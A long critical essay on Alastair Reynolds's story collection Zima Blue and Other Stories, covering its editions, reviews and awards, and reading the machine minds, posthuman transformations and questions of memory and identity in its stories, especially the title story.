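# Alastair Reynolds's Zima Blue and Other Stories and its machine minds

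## The book, its editions and its reception

*Zima Blue and Other Stories* is a science fiction collection by the Welsh writer Alastair Reynolds. Night Shade Books of San Francisco published it in 2006 with ten stories, and the British publisher Gollancz later published an edition with fourteen. The title story, "Zima Blue", first appeared in a magazine in 2005. Its central character, Zima, is a celebrated artist who learns that he began as a pool-cleaning robot. Robert Valley adapted the story into an animated film for Netflix in 2019.

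Reynolds worked as an astronomer before he wrote full time. From 1991 to 2004 he was at the European Space Agency's research and technology centre in the Netherlands. That experience strongly informs his fiction, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Reynolds, Alastair*. He sold his first story in 1990 and made his name with the novel *Revelation Space* (2000), which opened a long series about a galaxy where ancient machines, the Inhibitors, periodically wipe out intelligent life. None of the stories in the collection is set there. Reynolds collected his shorter Revelation Space pieces in *Galactic North*, which Gollancz also published in 2006, and reviewers have tended to compare the two books.

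Three terms need defining because Reynolds and his critics rely on them. A machine mind is an artificial being that Reynolds presents as aware, whatever kind of body it has. "Posthuman" describes a being, or a whole future, in which technology has changed people so much that "human" no longer clearly applies. A cyborg is a living body with machine parts. A machine mind in a lifelike body is easily mistaken for a cyborg. Zima's public, for example, believes he is a man who has had himself rebuilt, when he started out as a machine.

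The machine minds in the collection are also fairly modest. Duncan Lawie, reviewing it for the online magazine Strange Horizons, found no godlike artificial intelligence in the book, only a few instances of machines becoming conscious, and cited "Spirey and the Queen" and "Zima Blue" as the examples.

### Editions and contents

The stories included vary by edition. Author Wars' *Zima Blue* lists Night Shade's ten-story book as a $26.95 hardcover and a $14.95 paperback, both 280 pages long. Night Shade also sold a $49 limited hardcover, signed by Reynolds, which has 295 pages and one more story, "Digital to Analogue". The novelist Paul J. McAuley wrote the introduction.

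The Gollancz edition has "Digital to Analogue" as well, plus "Minla's Flowers", "Everlasting" and "Cardiff Afterlife". This has caused a little confusion in the bibliographies. According to Author Wars' *Zima Blue and Other Stories*, the edition's "A Note on the UK Edition" names only three additional stories, and SF Encyclopedia also counts three. Adding three gives the total of fourteen only if the count starts from the signed edition, which has eleven stories, rather than from the edition with ten.

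Sources also disagree about the date of the British release. Reynolds gives 2008 on his website's page *Zima Blue*, but the others give 2009. Gollancz's copyright page, which Author Wars quotes, gives 2009 as the year of first publication in this form, and *Zima Blue*, the sales page of Gollancz's parent company, Hachette, gives an on-sale date of 30 April 2009. The later date is surely right. Reynolds may have been remembering when he put the new version together, since one of the added stories, "Cardiff Afterlife", dates from 2008.

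Reynolds explains that the book grew because he had by then written sequels to two of the pieces. "Cardiff Afterlife" follows "Signal to Noise", and "Minla's Flowers" is another adventure of Merlin, the wanderer who already had two stories in the 2006 edition. The contents list in *Books*, a reader's catalogue on a University of York server, shows both new stories next to the ones they relate to, so the three Merlin stories run in a row.

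The table below gives the first publication of all fourteen stories. The dates up to 2006 come mainly from the science fiction index kept by Locus, an American trade magazine for the genre. The dates for the stories Gollancz added agree with *Books*.

| Story | First publication | Editions |
|---|---|---|
| "Enola" | *Interzone*, December 1991 | All |
| "Digital to Analogue" | *In Dreams* (anthology), 1992 | Signed limited; Gollancz |
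| "Spirey and the Queen" | *Interzone*, June 1996 | All |
| "Angels of Ashes" | *Asimov's*, July 1999 | All |
| "Merlin's Gun" | *Asimov's*, May 2000 | All |
| "Hideaway" | *Interzone*, July 2000 | All |
| "The Real Story" | *Mars Probes* (anthology), 2002 | All |
| "Everlasting" | *Interzone*, 2004 | Gollancz |
| "Zima Blue" | *Postscripts*, summer 2005 | All |
| "Beyond the Aquila Rift" | *Constellations* (anthology), 2005 | All |
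| "Understanding Space and Time" | Booklet for the Novacon convention, 2005 | All |
| "Signal to Noise" | The collection itself, 2006 | All |
| "Minla's Flowers" | *The New Space Opera* (anthology), 2007 | Gollancz |
| "Cardiff Afterlife" | 2008 | Gollancz |

The ten stories in the first edition span fifteen years, from "Enola", published the year Reynolds joined the space agency, to "Signal to Noise", the only new story. Several were hard to find by 2006. Novacon, a British convention, had printed only 400 copies of "Understanding Space and Time", and most of the magazine stories had appeared in Britain, where Night Shade's American readers were unlikely to have seen them.

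Reynolds wrote a short afterword to each story. Lawie thought they mainly placed the stories in Reynolds's life, and he got more out of the single long essay at the back of *Galactic North*. The afterwords are still the best evidence of what Reynolds thought he was doing in each story.

Both editions open with "The Real Story" and close with "Zima Blue". The two stories share a character, the journalist Carrie Clay, who narrates "Zima Blue", and a universe with faster-than-light travel, which Reynolds rules out in the Revelation Space books. Lawie noticed that Reynolds passes the technology off as alien, almost as if to discourage close scrutiny.

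### What the reviewers thought

Lawie reviewed the collection together with *Galactic North*, which he thought was the "stronger, more even collection" because the shared future history gives it a backbone. But he thought "Zima Blue" was the best single story in either book because it stands up to rereading. Knowing the ending, he noticed the quality of the writing more, and he felt this suited a piece about how people change or petrify over time.

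That is higher praise than it may sound, given Lawie's main complaint about both books. Reynolds likes to build a story around a late revelation that alters everything before it, and Lawie found that when you read several of these close together, you start trying to anticipate the revelation. "Zima Blue" has one too, but it still worked for him when he knew what was coming.

He was less consistently kind about the rest of the collection. He considered "Merlin's Gun" a highlight, with two strong characters who alternately help and compete with each other. He thought "Hideaway", which Reynolds wrote afterwards as a prequel, was too long for its plot and had too much background. He at first found "Signal to Noise" rather mawkish, but put this down to how well Reynolds had drawn a helpless man. He found "Spirey and the Queen" thoroughly entertaining, and liked how its ideas about human and nonhuman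 nature keep changing the course of the plot without slowing it down.

In *Zima Blue, Alastair Reynolds*, a review on his own website, Christian Sauvé calls Reynolds's novels "far too long" and says he has never found the Inhibitor universe very interesting. A book of short pieces set elsewhere was therefore just what he wanted, and he recommended it as an ideal introduction, even for readers who could not stand the novels. Lawie counted the missing backbone against the collection, but Sauvé considers it the chief attraction. They agree about what the book is like, and whether a reader enjoyed *Revelation Space* probably predicts which of them that reader will side with.

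Sauvé had favourites of his own. He called "Signal to Noise" strong and memorable, and saw in its near-future setting a promising direction for Reynolds if he ever wanted a rest from the far future. "Beyond the Aquila Rift" was as good on a second reading as on the first, perhaps better, which is much what Lawie found with "Zima Blue". Of "Understanding Space and Time" he wrote that it is "both overwritten and simplistic" and will thrill a certain kind of science fiction reader all the same, the kind who loves the genre for its attitude to knowledge. He described "Zima Blue" itself as a meditation on memory and art, without ranking it above the others. (He also counted eleven stories in the Night Shade paperback. It has the same 280 pages as the ten-story hardcover, so this looks like a slip.)

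Readers disagreed most about the Merlin stories. Neither of the two in the 2006 edition engaged Sauvé, who wondered if he should try them again. Lawie liked one and not the other. A blogger who read the British edition enjoyed it immensely apart from a few stories, and preferred the Merlin pieces to everything else in *Zima Blue* (2010). That edition had three Merlin stories, which may have contributed to this preference.

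Publishers Weekly, the American book trade magazine, reviewed the ten-story edition in one paragraph. Its reviewer called it a "solid collection" and identified betrayal as the main theme, whether through a loved one's accidental death or by a wartime authority that the characters had trusted. The reviewer's one reservation, which bears on the machine minds, was that Reynolds "may not always convince that intelligence leads to moral behavior". The reviewer did not say which stories prompted this criticism, which is odd in one way, because the reviewer assumes that Reynolds is trying to convince anyone of that.

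Hachette uses most of this paragraph, in nearly the same words, to advertise the Gollancz edition. It drops the reservation and adds a claim at the end that the stories offer "a more optimistic take on humanity's future" in which something human will survive. The same wording appears on Reynolds's website above his own note on the book. It reads like publisher's copy and should carry little weight as criticism, although Sauvé independently called the universe of the two Carrie Clay stories fairly optimistic.

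Simon Litten's review, *Zima Blue*, covered the fourteen-story edition for the Science Fiction and Fantasy Association of New Zealand. Litten had not read any of Reynolds's novels. He loved the book and compared it to a V8 engine, and his only criticism was that it made him want to buy more Reynolds. He did not discuss any individual story, but he described the book's range partly as running from what it means to remember to what it means to forget, which is a good summary of the story "Zima Blue".

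### Polls and awards

The collection received modest attention from the wider field. It was one of 29 collections in Locus' *Recommended Reading* (2007), a list of the previous year's best work that the magazine's editors and reviewers compile with other professionals. A title needs at least two favourable mentions to be included. "Signal to Noise" made the same list among the novelettes, the awards term for a piece between a short story and a novella in length.

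The magazine's readers then voted *Zima Blue* eighth among the year's collections and *Galactic North* fifth, with Neil Gaiman's *Fragile Things* first. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 2007* gives the full results. Readers put the two Reynolds books in the same order as Lawie had, though perhaps for the simpler reason that Reynolds's Revelation Space novels had a large following. Lawie himself expected those readers to be eager for *Galactic North*.

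"Signal to Noise" finished sixteenth among the novelettes. It did better in Britain, where it was one of six works shortlisted for the British Science Fiction Association's short fiction award, as the association's magazine, Vector, announced in *And the nominees are …* (2007). Members of the association and of that year's national convention gave the award to Ian McDonald's "The Djinn's Wife", according to SFScope's *British Science Fiction Award winners announced* (2007). "Signal to Noise" was the only story in the book that had not already been published elsewhere, so its shortlisting does not show that people thought it the best one there.

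Other stories in the collection had placed in earlier polls. Science Fiction Awards Database's *Alastair Reynolds* lists "Merlin's Gun" as eighth among the novelettes in the 2001 *Locus* poll, the best *Locus* result for any story in the collection. "Hideaway" came twenty-third in the same vote, but *Interzone*'s readers placed it joint fourth among the magazine's fiction. "The Real Story" came twenty-seventh in the 2003 *Locus* poll.

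"Zima Blue" came twenty-second in 2006 as a novelette, although the *Locus* index classes it as a short story. "Beyond the Aquila Rift", from the same year, came sixteenth, according to the Science Fiction Awards Database. No one could have guessed from these placings which of the two Lawie would prefer.

The standing of "Zima Blue" has since risen. Gardner Dozois had already reprinted it in his annual *The Year's Best Science Fiction*. When Gollancz published a career retrospective of Reynolds's short fiction in 2016, it included only three of the fourteen stories from the Gollancz edition of the collection: "Beyond the Aquila Rift", "Minla's Flowers" and "Zima Blue". In 2021, sixteen years after its first publication and two years after the film, "Zima Blue" won the Seiun Award for best translated story, which is voted on by members of the annual Japanese science fiction convention. This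 is the only win the Science Fiction Awards Database lists for anything in the collection.

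## Machine minds and altered humans in the other stories

Lawie named two stories in which machines become conscious but left out at least one more, "Enola", the oldest story in the book. In all three, people build a machine for one job, and it keeps changing until it becomes something they never planned. In "Understanding Space and Time", a man instead gives up his body and becomes more like a machine.

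### "Spirey and the Queen"

Reynolds sets this story in the Swirl, a young solar system whose planets are still forming out of debris. Two human powers have been fighting over it for centuries. They are so far apart that machines do the fighting, while people maintain and keep upgrading the machines. According to a reader on Goodreads, humanity in this future has divided into corporate factions with logos.

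The machines start out as weapons. Nobody in the Swirl sets out to create a mind, but the distances give both sides a reason to make their weapons smarter, because a weapon that has to wait hours for orders will lose to one that can decide for itself. Reynolds made much the same argument about real spacecraft in *Interview: Alastair Reynolds* (2012), published in the magazine Lightspeed. He said that robots on other planets have to work partly without human control because signals take so long to arrive, so we have to make them smart and will only make them smarter. He was talking about the Mars rover Curiosity, sixteen years after he published the story, so the interview doesn't prove what he had in mind in 1996, but his reasoning does explain why an army might keep upgrading its weapons for centuries without finding a good moment to stop.

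Reynolds modelled the artificial intelligence on social insects, which presumably explains the queen in the title. An ant colony can find food, build and defend itself even though no single ant understands much about the nest. Such a mind would be easy to miss, because a technician who inspected the weapons one at a time might never find anything unusual.

A senior officer learns that the machines are not quite the tools everyone takes them for, and her own side orders her death. The publisher's blurb, reproduced on Risingshadow, gives this story as its example of betrayal by a trusted wartime authority. If the weapons are aware, they may have their own opinion of the war, and her commanders could no longer count on them, which would explain why they want her silenced. The war is not what it seems either, and the reader's site Hermiene calls it "a faux war".

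The story portrays the machines more favorably than the people. The same Goodreads reader enjoyed the theme of "surprisingly benevolent AI" that evolves beyond humans' petty wars. An editor who reprinted the story was more guarded, writing in the anthology's headnote that small actions would have enormous consequences, both good and ill.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer who doubted that intelligence leads to moral behaviour may well have been thinking of this story, in which centuries of military upgrades produce a benevolent mind instead of the better killer you would expect. The outcome is more plausible than that objection suggests, because the machines do most of the fighting and presumably most of the dying. A mind made up of weapons would have a selfish reason to want the war over, even without any moral progress, so "benevolent" is a slightly generous word for it.

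### "Enola"

"Enola" is set after a war, in and around a ruined Sydney, where the survivors have made up a new mythology to explain the past. Its two main characters are a young nomad girl and a machine left over from the fighting. *Just After Thursday Book* (2010), a blog review, describes the machine as an intelligent weapon of mass destruction. The title recalls the Enola Gay, the American aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

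The weapon in "Enola" begins to change when it becomes clear that there is no reason to fight on and it has to find another role. Through extensive modifications, it develops beyond its programming and original function. This is nearly the opposite of what happens in the Swirl, where the war drives the upgrades.

The human response is different too. The girl and the machine feel an affinity for each other, and nobody marks her for death because of it. Part of the reason may be that the officer in "Spirey and the Queen" belongs to an organisation that depends on its machines being tools, while the girl does not and can accept the machine as it is.

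One Goodreads reader describes the story as the emergence of an artificial intelligence "and its confluence with humanity", and another as the way a lost civilisation leaves a legacy to the future. Both descriptions imply that by the end the weapon has become a way to pass something on to later generations. *No Revelations* (2011), another blog review, classes the story as hopeful, which is fair because the bomb turns out to have a better use.

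Reynolds says in his afterword that he is fond of "Enola", one of the first stories he sold. Some readers think it weak beside his later work, but the reviewer in *Just After Thursday Book* found it "simply beautiful" and put it among the best in the book. The same reviewer complained that "Spirey and the Queen" gets less punchy as it goes on.

### "Understanding Space and Time"

John Renfrew is at a base on Mars when a plague wipes out humanity on Earth. His colleagues die one by one, through illness or suicide, until he is alone. Then a hologram of Elton John appears at a white grand piano. Reynolds calls him only Piano Man, and he and Renfrew have long conversations.

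Readers disagree about what Piano Man is. *No Revelations* treats him as an AI. Vector's *Understanding Space and Time* (2006), by far the most detailed account of the story, calls the conversations a delusion that Renfrew indulges to cope with being alone. On this reading, he is mostly talking to himself, and the hologram doesn't count as a machine mind. That seems the better reading, since the conversations always push Renfrew further in a direction he has already chosen.

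Renfrew turns to the station's physics textbooks after giving up on its novels, which depress him, and its philosophy, which seems too remote from ordinary reality. He comes to feel that, as the last man alive, he has a duty to reach some final understanding. Vector's reviewer detects a growing ego here, and thinks it is a mild insanity that protects Renfrew from a worse one.

Piano Man spurs Renfrew on, but aliens called the Kind do the engineering. They rescue him after he nearly gets himself killed on a pointless trip outside the base, and tell him that the virus has since mutated and killed everything else on Earth. They offer to make new humans from his genes. He refuses, at least for now, because he still has some things to work out, so human company is the first thing he gives up, before he has changed at all.

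Next he gives up his body. He uploads his mind, asks the Kind to call him John, and becomes a kilometre-high mound of crystal on top of Pavonis Mons, a Martian volcano. The mound grows until the heat from his thinking starts to upset the planet's climate, and he has to leave. He spends the next fifteen million years growing in space. He becomes so dense that he consists mostly of nuclear matter, which is atomic nuclei packed solid, and later of quark matter, in which even the particles of the nucleus have broken down. The Kind have to brace him against his own gravity with material from an abandoned wormhole network. A pair of stars, at least one of them a pulsar, powers him.

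By this time there are human civilisations again, and they buzz around him like flies. He knows some of these people are asking the same questions he is, and he wishes them well, but his head start is too long for any of them to catch up.

Near the end, Renfrew splits his identity in two. One part goes on to the answer, and possibly to oblivion. The other waits until it hears that there is an answer, without learning what it is, and then chooses to shrink back into a human being. When the Kind ask the returned Renfrew what he has found out, he tells them he thinks it all makes sense, and they are not impressed. Dan Hartland, reviewing Reynolds's novel *House of Suns* for Strange Horizons, wrote that Reynolds treats their disappointment as misplaced and reveals that Renfrew wanted to understand himself at least as much as the universe.

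Vector's reviewer objected seriously that the middle of the story describes Renfrew's transformation but never conveys how it feels. This reviewer and Lawie both quote the sentence in which stars form and die while Renfrew gnaws at his problems. Lawie took it as a sign of how easily Reynolds handles enormous spans of time, while Vector's reviewer found it cold. Vector's reviewer is right to object. A mind made of quark matter arguably ought to seem cold, but the reader learns so little about what it was like to be that mind that it is hard to judge what Renfrew sacrifices or whether he is right to come back.

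Reynolds wrote the first version in a rush for the journal *Nature*, which wanted very short stories, but he couldn't make it short enough. He put the pieces away for about five years and finished the story on his honeymoon. In the 2012 interview he still counted it among his favourites.

### The Merlin stories and the rest

The Merlin stories contain the book's most dangerous altered beings, the Huskers, alien cyborgs who are systematically wiping humans out of the galaxy. Nymeria, reviewing the collection for Worlds Without End, compared them to the Borg of *Star Trek* "on steroids". People flee the Huskers in "Hideaway", and in "Merlin's Gun" Merlin finds the weapon he hopes will stop them. The Huskers are mainly a threat, and reviewers write far more about Merlin and the people he meets.

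"Minla's Flowers" has more bearing on the machine minds, though what people upgrade in it is their own tools. Merlin lands on a planet that has only just developed aircraft and whose sun will be destroyed in about a century. He has that long to get its people ready to leave. He sleeps through most of it, waking every couple of decades to give them another hint, and his hints lead them to atomic power. Minla, whom he first meets as a young girl, grows up to lead them and sacrifices millions so that a few can escape. The blog post *Zima Blue* praises Reynolds for making these decisions her own and not forced on her by circumstances.

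"Minla's Flowers" counts against the Publishers Weekly review. Minla's people become vastly more capable within one long lifetime, but she becomes morally worse. Reynolds would probably not have written such a character if he believed that intelligence reliably makes anyone good. In fairness to the reviewer, Reynolds published the story a year after the ten-story edition.

"Angels of Ashes" is a borderline case. Its religion began with an alien visit and aims to join human and machine, and one of its priests discovers that the faith is not what he thought. The story has robots, but readers tend to remember the religion and the quantum mechanics, and none of them describes a robot becoming conscious. "Digital to Analogue", "The Real Story", "Beyond the Aquila Rift", "Signal to Noise", "Cardiff Afterlife" and "Everlasting" have no machine mind in any important role. The contagion in "Digital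 to Analogue" spreads through sounds in dance clubs and infects people rather than machines.

### Slow waking and godlike minds

Taken literally, Lawie is right that the book has no godlike artificial intelligence. The obvious candidate is Renfrew, whom Hartland calls a "galaxy-spanning intellect", but he started out as a man. Hartland also calls the Kind godlike, but they are aliens, and Reynolds makes clear that their powers have limits. Still, a reader who knew only Lawie's remark would expect modest minds and be surprised to find one that needs a pulsar to run it. Renfrew even starts to say what he might be turning into, but someone interrupts him. Whether he is an exception to Lawie's claim depends on whether a human mind still counts as human once every part of it is artificial.

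Renfrew's rise is nothing like the singularity that many science fiction writers imagine, in which a machine learns to improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and the machine is soon far beyond human understanding. Lawie noted that the Revelation Space books have no room for a singularity either. He compared Reynolds with Charles Stross, who does write about singularities, and suspected that the difference came from their earlier careers, Stross's in computing and Reynolds's in astronomy.

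Physics is usually what limits Reynolds's minds. Renfrew has to deal with waste heat and his own weight, and his development takes millions of years even with alien help. The weapons in the Swirl improve only as fast as their human maintainers improve them, just as Zima's early upgrades depend on a series of owners.

A gradual awakening also changes how people can respond, because it is easier to miss than a sudden leap. When a machine wakes up over centuries, there may be no single upgrade that anyone could identify as the cause, and people can go on calling it a tool for as long as that suits them. The officer in "Spirey and the Queen" is in danger because she has noticed something that her side could easily have noticed but had good reason to ignore.

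In the Lightspeed interview, Reynolds described a similarly gradual future for space travel. He predicted "a kind of convergence", in which robots become more autonomous while people become a little more like machines in order to survive in space. He didn't say whether he thought the robots would be conscious. But a character in his novel *Blue Remembered Earth* (2012) remarks that the distinction between humans and robots will one day seem as insignificant as the one between Protestants and Catholics. Reynolds called the line flippant and said it had offended a friend of his, a Catholic scholar.

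## The title story: how a pool cleaner became an artist

Reynolds tells "Zima Blue" out of order. Zima is already in the pool when the story opens, and the reader learns why only later, from an interview Zima gave two weeks before. Chronologically, the story begins on Earth more than a thousand years earlier.

### From heirloom to artist

A talented young man with an interest in robotics built Zima as a hobby, at a time when many people were still trying to develop artificial intelligence. The robot's job was to clean a swimming pool, and the blue of the tiles was the first thing it saw. In Ximalaya's *Zima Blue 齐马蓝 23*, an instalment of a bilingual version of the story, Zima says that he began "as a project" and then became something "like an heirloom or a pet". Each generation of owners made him cleverer and handed him on to the next, much as people kept improving the weapons in "Spirey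 and the Queen". The law granted him independence once he reached a certain level of intelligence, and after that he upgraded himself.

By the time Zima is famous, everyone has forgotten that he began as a robot. He and the public believe he is a man who had himself rebuilt to withstand radiation and crushing pressure. The literary scholar Ștefana Iosif (2024), in *Between the Non-Human and the New Human*, notes that he remembers an operation centuries ago to improve his neural connections and wrongly takes it for his first. It is strange that a whole society forgot what he was, since the officials who granted the robot its independence must have known. But people in this future live so long that they forget much of their past.

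Zima's toughened body let him look for inspiration where no other painter could survive, and he made his name with enormous murals of the cosmos. Then he accidentally got a small patch of blue on a nearly finished canvas. In *The Missing Piece of Labor in a Posthuman World*, an essay mainly about the film, Aguilar Alcalá (2021) calls this a Freudian slip and quotes Zima's description of the effect, "a short circuit to some intense, primal memory". Zima had no idea what the memory was of, but he kept using the colour.

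Blue gradually took over Zima's pictures as they grew larger. The text on Ximalaya describes sheets of blue twenty kilometres high, standing over private islands or rising from stormy seas, while sponsors competed to host the next one. Later panels extended through the top of the atmosphere and curved around so that a viewer could see nothing else. Eventually Zima painted entire planets.

Carrie Clay, the narrator, never thought much of this work. In Xiaoyuzhou's *Zima Blue 齐马蓝 16*, another instalment, she reflects that only Zima's cyborg modifications made it unusual, and that admiring it was like praising a painting because the artist had held the brush between his teeth. Zima agrees with her about the murals, saying that they came from the heart but were "ultimately soulless". The public was more impressed because it believed that a man had modified himself in this way, but Zima had begun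 as a pool-cleaning machine.

### Yves Klein and the pool on Murjek

Zima's work will remind many readers of Yves Klein, the French artist who painted canvases in a single blue, and Reynolds mentions him in the story. In January 1957 Klein showed eleven identical ultramarine canvases at a gallery in Milan, and in 1960 he patented the formula for his colour, according to Centre Pompidou's *The untold story of the International Klein Blue (IKB) of Yves Klein*. Zima Blue is a powdery aquamarine rather than ultramarine, but both artists are identified with a single colour.

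Klein used his blue to suggest the infinite. MoMA's *Yves Klein. Blue Monochrome* quotes him on "the possibility of being immersed in the immeasurable existence of color". A reader who has Klein in mind will therefore expect Zima's planet-sized expanse of blue to be about something vast, but it's a picture of a tile. Zima also takes the immersion literally. Aguilar Alcalá argues that both artists went beyond representing things and represented an absence. This works for Klein but is hard to accept for Zima, because his blue depicts tiles that exist.

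Once Zima became fixated on the colour, he searched for its origin. His own memory did not go back far enough but, as Iosif points out, he had scientific records to fill in the rest, and he used them to trace the colour back to the pool.

Zima rebuilds the pool on Murjek, a waterlogged planet known only for having the 171st duplicate of Venice. When Carrie sees it, a small yellow robot is gluing in the last of the tiles. Some are chipped and cracked, which suggests that Zima has brought the originals. She asks him if "a shabby-looking swimming pool" isn't a bit of a letdown after his work on whole planets, and he tells her that his quest ends here. By then Reynolds has already shown her most of the explanation, including a simple machine doing a simple job.

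For his final work, Zima gets into the water, gives up the mind that centuries of upgrades had built, and swims lengths. After a week the crowd starts to leave. In the opening pages, reproduced on the Russian-language reading site Knigogid, the tourist ships head back into space and the disappointed critics pack their bags. Carrie stays and watches for hours as a pale figure moves up and down so slowly that it could pass for a floating corpse. The change takes moments in the film but days in the story, where the crowd's boredom shows how little Zima now needs an audience.

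### Carrie Clay and her AM

Carrie is about a thousand years old, and her brain ran out of room for memories centuries ago. Her Aide Memoire, or AM, stores the ones that no longer fit and advises her on choices. Zima insists that she leave it behind for the interview, and the thought frightens her.

She also wants the AM there for a professional reason, because nobody can dispute what was said if an AM was listening. Zima has chosen her because people trust her to set the record straight, especially near the ends of their lives, so it's odd that he forbids her to record their conversation. He tells her he wanted to talk to her, not to "some surrogate recording device", and that he would like to help her.

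Zima thinks the AM is harming her. He argues that what it holds is more like photography than living memory, because the process is mechanical and leaves no room for imagination or for details "to be selectively misremembered". A reader on Douban, a Chinese review site, singles out the line that takes this argument furthest, that there is no art without fallibility and no truth without art.

The story supports the first half of that claim, because Zima's best work began with a slip of the brush. The second half is harder to accept. Zima learned from the slip that the colour mattered to him, but he could learn that he used to clean a pool only from records, which are what he warns Carrie about. His argument works better against relying on the AM for everything than against accurate memory.

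Zima's argument is also stronger about choices than about memory. The AM even advises Carrie on whether to order red or white wine, and Zima warns her that if she never ignores it, her life will become "a set of predictable responses".

Some invented figures show how that could happen. Suppose Carrie has chosen red wine six times and white four times, and the AM recommends whichever she has chosen more often. It recommends red and she agrees, so the record is now seven reds out of eleven, and the next recommendation is red again. If she keeps taking the AM's advice, she will never drink white again, even though she started with only a mild preference for red. After ten such dinners the record is sixteen reds out of twenty, and after ninety it is ninety-six out of a hundred. In general, after *n* dinners the share of red is (6 + *n*)/(10 + *n*), which approaches 1.

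Red is the best guess for any single evening, but if the AM recommends it every evening, Carrie stops drinking white. The AM also grows more confident, because it is counting choices that it made for her. A cleverer AM could keep the old proportions by recommending white four times in ten, but then Carrie would be repeating her past tastes in random order, and they could still never change.

That is why Zima's advice to ignore the AM now and then makes sense. One white after those hundred dinners would leave the record at ninety-six reds out of 101, and the AM would go on recommending red. Iosif makes the same point: the machine treats an exception as a one-off, while for a person it may change something. A person who ordered the sensible wine for a thousand years would probably "petrify", a word from Lawie's Strange Horizons review.

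Carrie takes the advice and has dismissed the AM by the opening scene. Trying to remember the name of her first newspaper, back on Mars, she asks the AM, gets no answer, and needs another moment to remember that it's gone.

Iosif emphasizes an earlier scene in which Carrie still has the AM, and it can't find the name of an old artist who drew endless waterfalls and interlocking lizards (evidently M. C. Escher). Iosif takes this as a sign that human memory is more encompassing, if less factual. But Carrie can't remember the name either. She has a picture in her head and no label for it, roughly as Zima did with his blue.

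Aguilar Alcalá quotes Carrie's later conclusion that Zima picked her because he wanted "to help someone move on, before he did the same", and not only for her skill with a life story.

### Asimov, a swim and Oliver Sacks

In his afterword to *Zima Blue*, Reynolds says he had long wanted to write about a robot that becomes a family heirloom and grows cleverer over the centuries. He knew that Isaac Asimov had already done this in "The Bicentennial Man" (1976). That didn't deter him, because he thinks science fiction is much less about new ideas than about new ways to think about old ones, but he still needed a new way to think about this one. He set the story aside for years, until he went for a swim to clear his head while struggling to think of any stories at all.

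Asimov's robot, Andrew, starts out as a household servant. He has a gift for carving wood, earns money from it and buys his freedom. He spends most of two centuries becoming human, replacing his metal body with artificial organs and campaigning for the law to recognise him as a man. The last obstacle is that he can't die, so he has a surgeon alter his brain to make it run down. The world's government declares him a man just before he dies.

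Andrew and Zima both begin as property, become artists, gain their freedom and rebuild themselves. Andrew always knows he is a robot and wants to become a man. Zima believes he is a man until he discovers that he is a robot, and then he goes back to being a pool cleaner. Each gives up a mind that might have lasted indefinitely. Andrew needs witnesses when he does this, because only other people can grant him the status he wants, while Zima keeps swimming after most of his audience has gone home.

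The other big change is that Zima forgets what he used to be. Andrew's campaign depends on everyone knowing what he was, and his story wouldn't work if he could forget it.

The story mentions a man who searched despairingly for a shade of blue he had glimpsed as a child, and finally found it on a beetle in a natural history museum. Reynolds thinks something like this happened to the neurologist Oliver Sacks, whom he remembers talking about it on television, but he isn't sure and apologises if he has the details wrong. He considers it fitting to record the doubt, since the story is partly about memory.

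### Is it the same Zima throughout?

Zima is a difficult case for two views of what makes someone the same person over time, a question philosophers have long disagreed about. One view is that it is the body, including the brain. The other follows John Locke, who proposed in the seventeenth century that a person's past extends only as far back as their consciousness of it, which most readers have taken to mean memory.

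The bodily view explains more simply how Zima could still be the pool cleaner. His owners kept adding to one machine, and as far as we know nobody scrapped it and started again. Zima has no doubt that he was the early robot. He calls it "I" and says of the owners, "They added things to me." But very little of that robot may be left after a thousand years of improvements. This needn't defeat the bodily view, since people replace much of the matter in their own bodies and don't think they have become someone else. It does mean that what has lasted is an unbroken history more than any particular set of parts.

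Under Locke's strict memory test, the artist and the pool cleaner were different people for as long as the artist couldn't remember the pool. Looking up his past wouldn't make them the same person, because learning a fact about your past isn't the same as remembering it. But Zima reacted to the blue before he had looked anything up. Something of the first robot had survived every upgrade, too vague to count as a memory but strong enough to take over his life. Philosophers who find Locke's test too strict often require only that each stage of a person's life remember some of the stage before. Zima could pass that test if no owner ever erased all his memories.

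Carrie has a vague memory of this kind too. As she watches the pool, she likes the idea of selling Zima's story to her first newspaper and going back to the old place, even though she can't remember what it was called. Although she was born human and he was built, both feel drawn to a beginning they have mostly forgotten.

Zima is still in the pool if the body is what counts, but if memory is, he is gone once the swimmer can no longer remember having been an artist. Critics of the film have argued about whether the ending is happy or sad, and the answer may depend on which view you accept. Reynolds has Carrie raise the question early on, when she reminds Zima that he had talked about retiring, not dying. Zima replies that either way it would be a withdrawal from public life. This evades the question, and Reynolds doesn't make him answer it, though Zima does refer to the early robot as "I",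 which favours the body.

### Iosif's posthumanist reading

Iosif has written the fullest academic account of the prose story. She reads it through posthumanism, a school of thought that tries not to treat humans as the centre and measure of everything.

Iosif begins her case about Carrie with the novelist Philip K. Dick, who argued that people turn into androids when they become obedient and, above all, predictable. Dick thought the ability to make exceptions set a human mind apart. Carrie's dependence on the AM is therefore making her more like a machine, while Zima has been developing in the other direction. Iosif pairs them as opposites who meet somewhere in the middle.

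She argues that Zima's owners taught him to look up to human beings. With each upgrade they pushed him further towards a human ideal he had never chosen, and he absorbed it. She compares him to colonised peoples who had to adopt the colonisers' idea of success. In her view, he sheds that ideal when he returns to the pool, and she thinks it would be foolish to see this as choosing "the existence of an inferior being".

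Iosif's reading gives Zima's decision some dignity, and the story supports part of it. He was property for generations, with no say in what his owners added. Even his freedom depended on becoming clever enough to meet somebody else's standard, which supports Iosif's case better than most of the details she uses. But Zima says only that his owners made him cleverer, not that they were trying to make him human, and they could have wanted a cleverer machine simply because it would clean the pool better.

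The comparison with colonised peoples is also weaker than it looks. They had lives and cultures of their own before anyone interfered, whereas the first robot cleaned a pool and had hardly any capacity to prefer that life. The upgrades that Iosif regards as coercion also gave Zima the ability to reject them.

Iosif has more trouble with the line between humans and machines. She writes that in Zima's world "the question of essences loses traction", so that a being simply is what it is, but also that however much anyone alters themselves, "their categorization is clear based on their human or machine origin". If origin settles the matter, the line remains firm and Zima was always a machine, whatever he became. Iosif does say that origins will probably stop working as a test in the future, which might resolve the contradiction if the rule about origin only described what people currently believe.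 But she also treats Zima's return to his origin as right for him, and that relies on the rule.

Iosif's account of where Zima's ambition comes from doesn't hold together either. She claims that artificial intelligence is "built with a self-improvement algorithm embedded in its model", so that once it was indestructible it would seek whatever it still lacked, such as empathy and creativity. She thinks Zima confirms this, but he did nothing to improve himself until he was legally independent, and his owners made all the earlier upgrades. A drive that was in him from the start would also undercut her argument that his owners imposed the ideal on him. Zima also eventually stops improving himself. Iosif allows that a radical shift in a machine's inclinations could interrupt the process, but Zima's shift undoes most of his improvements.

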